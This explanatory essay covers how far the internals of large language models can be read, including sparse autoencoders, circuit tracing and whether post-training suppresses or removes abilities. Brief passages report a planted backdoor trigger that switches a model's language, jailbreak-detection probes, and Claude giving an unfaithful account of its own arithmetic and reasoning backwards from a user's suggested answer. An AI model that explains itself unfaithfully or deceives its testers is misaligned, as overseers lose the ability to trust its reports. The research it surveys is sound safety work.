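# How far the inside of a large language model can be understood, and why training tends to suppress behaviours rather than remove them

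## How a language model computes and what training changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the network transforms its input. Nobody writes the rules by which the network turns a question into an answer. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

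A developer can inspect every weight in a language model and still be unable to explain an output. A developer who trains a model to stop doing something also cannot easily tell whether the training deleted the ability or only blocked it. Suppose a company has an assistant that answers French questions in French, and trains it to answer only in English. Afterwards it replies in English to every French question the testers try. These replies don't show whether the model can still answer in French, and finding out requires some knowledge of what happens inside it.

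### One token's path through the network

A French speaker would finish the prompt "Le contraire de petit est" ("the opposite of small is") with "grand". For a language model to process this prompt, software first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which also carries information about the token's position. In Gaperon-8B, the model that Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

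The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept separately for each token position. Every later component reads from this total and adds its own result to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer performs two additions, where h is the residual stream:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a "query" for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" for that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream, so the position of "est" can receive information from "contraire" and "petit".

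The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and it has one activation per token. More generally, activations are all the numbers the network computes while processing a text, so they change from one text to the next while the weights stay fixed.

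After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Software then picks a token, such as "grand", appends it to the text and runs the network again.

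Researchers know part of how a model gets from "petit" to "grand". A feature is a property of the text that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the network then put into the language of the question. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in small models, the largest with about a billion weights. Languages share features in the middle layers and separate again in the late ones. When the researchers zeroed one language's late-layer features and added another's, words in the second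 language rose substantially in the model's ranking of predicted words, though a perfect prediction usually took further adjustment.

If large assistants work the same way, a fairly small change near the output could stop one from answering in French while leaving almost all of the earlier computation intact. These experiments do not show that training makes such a change.

### Why access to the weights is not understanding

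Anyone with the weights can repeat every step above and record every number. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers are still not an explanation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip because a programmer wrote code for it, which another programmer could find, whereas no line of code makes a language model answer in French.

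It is hard to identify which part of a model produces a given behaviour. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which many researchers attribute to superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Quanta Magazine also describes models with several independent clusters of components that do exactly the same job, and models in which other components took over the work of a part that researchers had switched off. So if a researcher disables a suspected "French" component and the model still produces French, that component may still have been responsible for the French before it was disabled.

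Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably reveal how it computed it. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the one.

### What each stage of training scores

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The weights start out random. The network predicts the next token of some text, and the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. An algorithm works out which way to nudge each weight to make that token slightly more likely, and repeats this trillions of times. If enough of the text is French, the model learns French. The result is a "base model", which continues documents and does not reliably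 answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook on the later stages, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Those later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but applies it to example answers, usually skipping the tokens of the question. To get rid of French answers, the company would collect French questions with English replies and train the model to make each token of the replies more likely. The nudges are smaller than in pretraining. According to Lambert, the peak step size for the open model OLMo 2 was thirty times smaller in this stage.

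Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole answers. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher number. The assistant then generates answers of its own, and training adjusts its weights to increase

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Here KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. If the raters always prefer English, French answers get low rewards. A newer variant replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In this example, the check could be a program that detects French.

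Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, aims at the same objective but needs neither a reward model nor freshly generated answers. It works directly on pairs, here an English answer marked as preferred and a French one marked as rejected. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

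where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the starting model, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The updates are largest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

Training changes weights throughout the network, but all of these scores depend only on text and its probabilities, not on how the network computes its output. Two networks that give identical probabilities to every answer in the training data would therefore get the same score, even if one had no French left and the other still had all of its French but suppressed it in its late layers.

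Rafailov and colleagues start their derivation from the known result that the ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to total one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose the assistant originally answered French questions in French 95% of the time, and every English answer now earns 10β more reward than every French one. The odds of a French answer fall from 19 to 1 in favour to about 1 to 1,160, and no finite reward would reduce them to zero. Real training only approximates this solution, and the formula describes the model's outputs, not what happens to its weights. Still, the objective calls for reweighting answers the model could already give, and the penalty discourages larger changes.

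### Capability, disposition, suppression and removal

Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why a developer might be content with this. A model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Awareness of the misconception is a capability, meaning something the model can do under some input or after slight further training. How often the model repeats it is a disposition, meaning what it tends to do across situations, given what it can do. The company in the French example has clearly changed a disposition, but its assistant may or may not still have the capability.

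Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves most of what produces it in the weights. Removal leaves the model no closer to the behaviour than one that never learned it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of attempts to make models lose particular knowledge, describes a middle level between suppression and true forgetting, where the internal representation is weaker but not gone. It classes most methods that use further training as suppression.

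Removal should be judged against a model that never learned the behaviour, because such a model may still know things that help it learn. A model that has read a great deal of Spanish and Italian but no French would presumably learn French quickly, so an assistant whose French has really been removed should relearn it just as quickly, but no faster. Suppressing a behaviour more strongly does not bring a model closer to removal. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared edited models with ones retrained without the unwanted data. It found that methods that simply lower the probability of that data left models further from the retrained model than methods designed to restore the earlier distribution.

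### Three tests of absence

The easiest test is to ask the assistant many French questions and count the French answers. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, so a run of English answers proves much less than a single French one. The input that reveals a capability can be very specific. Gaperon-8B's developers planted a trigger during pretraining, a three-word Latin phrase that switches the model's English output to French, and Kulumba and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.9%. A tester working in English who never typed those words would have no reason to suspect that the trigger existed. More ordinary inputs can also reveal what a model seems to lack. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that had supposedly forgotten a fact mostly produced it once the experimenters supplied the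 wording that normally surrounds it. The equivalent test for the assistant would be to begin its reply with "La réponse est" and let it continue.

A second test looks at activations. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from the numbers inside the network, and check whether it can still find that property. A probe will probably detect French in the assistant's activations even if the assistant can no longer write French, because it still has to understand French questions. A probe can also miss something that is there. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes that recognised ordinary French text at every layer of Gaperon-8B. After the Latin trigger, which switches the model's output to French, the same probes detected English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the activations at the last position in any of those layers abolished the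 switch, so the signal was present in a form the probes had not been trained to detect. It is less certain why they missed it. The researchers suggest that the signal runs at right angles to the usual French direction, but they also found that the usual direction was poorly defined in those layers.

The most demanding test is relearning. Researchers train the assistant on a few French answers, measure how fast its French returns, and do the same with a model that never learned French. If the assistant's French returns much sooner than the other model learns it, the ability was still largely in the weights. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks trained to stop reporting one attribute of their input, counts a detector as recovered only if it distinguishes inputs with the attribute from inputs without it, since a stronger output alone could be noise. By the same standard, French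 words scattered at random would not count as a return of French. Making the comparison model requires pretraining a similar network on text with the French taken out, which is feasible for a small model but very expensive for a large one.

### Two disagreements

Researchers disagree about how much of a network's computation people can understand. Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so most may still be unidentified. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

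Researchers also disagree about how much post-training changes a model. In what Lambert calls the elicitation view, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's potential and post-training draws it out. A stronger version, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", holds that post-training mostly teaches style and format. Lambert thinks this version is wrong, partly because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on a wide range of other tests. Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of the computing power spent on leading models, and he expects even the elicitation view to hold only where post-training is light.

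The French assistant shows how the two disputes are connected. If its makers could read the network, they could check whether training had removed the machinery for writing French or only suppressed it. Otherwise they have to infer this from behaviour, and an assistant that can no longer write French looks the same as one that can but never does.

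## The view that most of the computation is still unread

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks, think they can so far decode only a small part of what a large model computes. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field "still has considerable distance to cover" on most of its goals. They set a demanding standard for understanding a network, which is to know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it more precisely.

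The review describes reverse engineering as splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Much of the difficulty starts with the first step, because the network's built-in parts, neurons and attention heads, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers also can't assume that a network solves a problem the way a person would. One small transformer learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) with a Fourier transform, a strategy its investigators recognised only in retrospect.

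### More features than dimensions

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An observer who sees it active learns very little about what the model has detected.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in networks small enough to analyse completely. They generated artificial data in which each feature is either absent (zero) or present with some strength. The network squeezes the list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

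h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a list of adjustable constants, and each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

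Storing an extra feature lowers the network's error whenever that feature occurs. But when features have overlapping directions, one active feature makes others look slightly active, and this interference raises the error. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference adds less error as features become rarer. When they are rare enough, the network does better by storing more features than there are dimensions.

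*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and of attempts to apply it, works through a case with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions have length one and sit 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The same calculation gives 1 for a direction with itself and cos 120°, or −0.5, for a direction with either of the others.

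| Features active at strength 1 | The three readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single active feature exactly, because the interference is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. With two active features, the readout identifies the right ones but gives each at half its strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as with no active features, so no method of reading them could distinguish the two cases.

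Large models have much more room for features. Gaperon-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, in which two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so one active feature shifts the reading of another by less than 2%. If a hundred unrelated features of equal strength are active at once, the shifts partly cancel and add up to about 10/64, or 16%. A model can tolerate that if it only has to detect whether a feature is on or off. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so 4,096 dimensions could hold far more than 4,096 features.

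Superposition complicates the use of probes too. Shi and colleagues consider two on-or-off features stored in one dimension, so that the activation is the first minus the second. A readout with ReLU recovers both unless they occur together, which is rare if the features are rare. But a linear probe can account for at most half of the variation in either feature. If a probe for French did poorly on the assistant, the model could still be storing French in a form that a linear probe can't read.

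It is less clear how closely real models follow the toy ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they did not know which of their results would carry over, and some researchers argue that individual neurons are more readable than this account implies. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They illustrate the reason with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is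 ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the less readable neuron. They concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models with fully readable neurons, and turned to untangling the activations after training.

### Untangling the activations with a sparse autoencoder

Untangling may be possible because, when only a few features are active at a time, researchers can often identify them from fewer numbers than there are features. According to the results that Shi and colleagues collect, a method that searches for a sparse explanation needs on the order of k log(d/k) dimensions, where d is the number of features and k the number active at once. A single linear readout that has to work for every combination needs close to k² dimensions. For a million features with a hundred active, these come to roughly 900 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors that could change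 both. But the results assume that the feature directions are already known, and in a trained network researchers have to estimate them from the activations.

The sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, is the best-known way to do this. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They first ran text through the model and recorded 8 billion lists of activations. An encoder turns each list x into a longer list of strengths f:

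f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

A decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, one for each entry in a learned dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants b and c to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The researchers tried dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. If the method works, the activations for a French question might be represented by a strong "French" entry, a weaker "question" entry and a few others, with all remaining entries at zero. People, or another language model, then read the texts on which an entry is most active and describe the entry.

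Many of the entries look meaningful. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent" and another for hedging or hesitating, whether literal or figurative. Some also affect behaviour. When Anthropic amplified an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The doubts are about how much the method misses, and whether its entries match the features that the model itself uses.

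### What the dictionaries miss

No dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance at one middle layer, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted the unexplained share as

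0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of entries. By this formula a dictionary of 16,000 entries leaves about 31% unexplained and one of a million about 22%, and no size gets below 18.6%. The last figure extrapolates beyond the dictionaries that the researchers measured, so it describes a trend and does not prove a limit. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly in the same contexts as smaller ones.

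Variance is a poor guide to how much the missing part affects a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representations of concepts into two components, the smaller of which held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this small component for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder had the same result in only 5%. The experiment used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues knew of no replication. Conversely, one dictionary used 593 entries to represent a direction with very high variance that had no effect on the model's output after the first token. The unexplained 35% in Claude 3 Sonnet could therefore contain very little that matters, or most of the computation behind a particular behaviour.

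The training objective can also favour the wrong dictionary. Shi and colleagues recount a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated artificial data from two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary with a thousand entries got a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two. This is feature splitting, in which the autoencoder breaks one feature into many narrower entries. Makelov's team also looked for a yes-or-no property of word position in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They found it spread over at least ten entries, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious meaning in common.

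In feature absorption, an entry with a clear meaning does not activate on some of the cases it should cover. For example, the feature "is the word *short*" never occurs without the feature "starts with S". An accurate dictionary uses two entries for "short", which gives a sparsity penalty of 2 in the simplest version of the calculation. If the entry for "short" also includes the "starts with S" direction, that entry alone reconstructs the activations just as well, with a penalty of 1. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" entry that does not activate on "short".

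Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. An entry for words beginning with S agreed well with a separately trained probe, but it was inactive on "short", where a different entry carried the first-letter information. Zeroing that other entry lowered the logit for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the average incorrect letter, while zeroing any other entry changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate was as high as 0.35. The tests covered only first-letter spelling, and the rate depends on thresholds the researchers chose by hand. Even so, a developer who watched a single "French" entry to see whether the assistant was using French could miss some cases because of absorption.

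Dictionaries can also differ when their training starts from different random numbers, and how much depends on the method. In one comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 entries each, 94% of the entries in the first had a close match in the second. But autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's output, with no term for local reconstruction, learned different entries each time. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the entries that reappear carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns and have weak effects. Several unstable directions together often span a space that does recur. This suggests that the information is in the network but can be divided up in more than one way, so it is risky to treat any single entry as a basic unit of the model.

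Some of what a model represents may not correspond to a direction. Researchers have found days of the week and months arranged in circles, and character counts arranged along a curve. A sparse autoencoder can only approximate such a shape, using many separate entries that each cover a short stretch of it.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore used artificial data with known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The same study also trained dictionaries with some parts frozen at random values on a real model. On a standard test of whether written descriptions predict when entries are active, these dictionaries scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones, so a good score is weak evidence that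 a dictionary has found the model's own features. Training does help on a harder test, in which researchers had to control a known circuit by editing a few entries. A dictionary with randomly chosen directions did markedly worse on it.

### A practical test at Google DeepMind

An imperfect dictionary might still be good enough for practical work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, with probes that could use only a few entries of a sparse autoencoder.

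The training set had 4,046 examples. Some wrapped a harmful request in a "jailbreak", which is text intended to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others included harmful-looking text but asked for something harmless, such as a count of its words. The team tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that looked harmful. They had expected the sparse probes to do well on these prompts, since a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

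The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 could, and it also worked on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

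Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder is working as intended and the ordinary probe combines many concepts. Alternatively, the feature may exist but the autoencoder fails to learn it. In either case, they saw this result and similar ones from other groups as evidence against the method's practical usefulness. They stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

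*Position* (2025), a defence of sparse autoencoders, argues that the negative results all concern concepts researchers chose in advance, and that the method is better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The Google DeepMind experiment gives this some support. The autoencoder revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in accidental ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before running its comparison. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data. The makers of the French assistant already know what they are looking for, so an ordinary probe would probably serve them better. A sparse autoencoder would be more useful if training had left behind an ability that nobody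 suspects.

### Tracing one answer through the network

Even a complete list of features would not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers also need to know which features affect which others. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a way to map these connections, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

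The method studies a "replacement model", which imitates the original but has more readable parts. A cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. "Cross-layer" means that a feature at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

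To study a prompt, the researchers run it through the original model and copy the attention patterns, which record how much each position draws on the others. They hold these patterns fixed in the replacement model. Wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference. The replacement then gives the same output as the original on that prompt, and the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, remove the weak connections, and group similar features by hand.

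One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. These combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The second route was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

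The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital led the model to give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses an intermediate step for the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

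### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and they say it is difficult to quantify. They describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes.

The error nodes give some idea of how much is missing. *Circuit Tracing* reports that in its 18-layer model, 61% of the influence running from input to output, weighted by strength, passed only through features. The other 39% passed through at least one error node, which nobody can interpret. With an earlier kind of transcoder, which works on one layer at a time, only 37% passed solely through features at the same total size. Part of the improvement may come from the shorter paths in the newer graphs, since a short path is less likely to include an error node.

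Another gap is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can show what information moves between positions but not why the model fetched it. In one example, a user asks for a calculation that involves the cosine of 23,423 and mentions having worked out the answer as 4. Claude can't compute this cosine. The next step is to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude divides 4 by 5 and presents 0.8 as its value. The graph clearly shows this backwards reasoning, but not why Claude paid attention to the user's answer in the first place, which is probably what a developer would most want to know.

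When a graph shows no sign of a mechanism, the model may not have used it, or the method may have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", active before Claude began the line ending in that word, but in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Claude may not have planned the rhymes, or the transcoder may have no features for the words it planned. If a search for French in the assistant found nothing, the same two explanations would be possible.

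Each graph also covers only one prompt. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for slight variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary. The Dallas graph is therefore not a general account of how Claude recalls capitals. To show that a model cannot produce some behaviour, researchers would need to know how it processes prompts they haven't tried.

### The reply, and whether there is time

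Researchers who want to reverse-engineer whole networks can answer that these faults come from young tools and that some are already shrinking. Moving from single-layer to cross-layer transcoders reduced the share of influence that passes through error nodes. Smith and colleagues, despite their doubts, noted that a small change to the autoencoder's loss had made substantial progress against absorption. They also wrote that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

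A model may not contain a definite set of features to find. Smith and colleagues said it was unclear to them that "true concepts" exist inside a model at all. Bricken and colleagues took no firm position on whether networks are composed of features or features are just a convenient description. They found that some of the same features appear in different models, which suggests that these are more than products of a single training run. If there is no definite set, better tools could still give more useful descriptions, but the work would have no clear end.

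Amodei gives the best-known argument for continuing to study the inside of models. He thinks behavioural tests are least reliable where they matter most, because a model that deceives people can also deceive its testers. Developers who rely on these tests can discover a jailbreak only by finding an input that works. If they could see inside a model, they might block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. He compares the goal to a brain scan that would detect a wide range of problems, so that developers could treat the model and scan it again.

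He is confident that this can be done in time mainly because of recent progress. A year before he wrote, researchers couldn't trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it. He also describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help investigators find a flaw that they know has been planted. It is weaker evidence about flaws that arise by themselves, or about models that have none.

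In 2025, Amodei forecast a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and he could still be right. Anthropic also aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but research published in 2026 gives little sign that this is close. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues wrote of neural networks that "we do not understand how they work or reliably control what they do". They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

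Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date he forecast for the MRI. To gain time, he called for more interpretability research at AI companies and universities, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He argued that the export limits could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

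## The view that individual neurons are already readable

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders exist because most researchers think neurons are too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for this. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and helped find some of the evidence he now rejects. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. He thinks most neurons in a modern network have one main job, sometimes with related side jobs, so researchers can study the network itself instead of training a second one to untangle it.

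If he is right, the makers of the French assistant could look at the neurons that handle French before and after the training, without first building a dictionary that might leave some of the French out.

### Rereading the early evidence

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, "cats and cars" described the pictures that activated the neuron but not what it was detecting in them.

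In 2019, Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had too few neurons and stored the car feature as a combination of other neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. But that explanation requires some later neuron to recover the feature, and Cammarata now reports that none does. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

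InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools and architectural flaws that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network with existing architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is strong evidence against the old explanation that the network mixes concepts because it has too few neurons, since the retrained network had no more neurons than the original.

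He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room caused the mixing, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons that responded to unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

All of this concerns a network that classifies images. Clean neurons in a language model would not rule out superposition there either, because it could still occur in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons, and each one adds its output to this stream, which has only 4,096 dimensions. The neurons' output directions outnumber the dimensions by 112 to one, so many of them have to overlap, however clear each neuron's function is. Conversely, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that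 mixed neurons don't prove superposition, because a network's features can have separate directions that don't line up with its neurons.

### How a neuron acquires side jobs

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron also starts to respond to something related to what it first detected, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step made sense given the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had put two unrelated things together at random.

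He first described the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1, which still produces messy late layers, and tracked the least readable neurons he could find. They too had spread into neighbouring territory.

Under superposition, by contrast, the network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so an investigator who knew one of a neuron's jobs would learn almost nothing about the others. If neurons grow as Cammarata describes, an investigator who knows the main job has a good idea of where to look for the rest. The side jobs still matter, because a developer who labelled this neuron "iy" and looked no further would not know that it helps the model recognise "do it yourself".

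### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than the ones described earlier. The feed-forward block computes two numbers for each neuron, a "gate" g and an "up" value u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a direction fixed in training. Because u can be negative, a can be too, and the neuron then pushes the stream in the direction opposite to w. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as two "poles", each of which can have its own role.

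In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata contrasts these figures with two from 2023. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in their one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the three projects used different models, tools and scoring rules, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from differences in the neurons and how much from changes in how researchers examine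 them.

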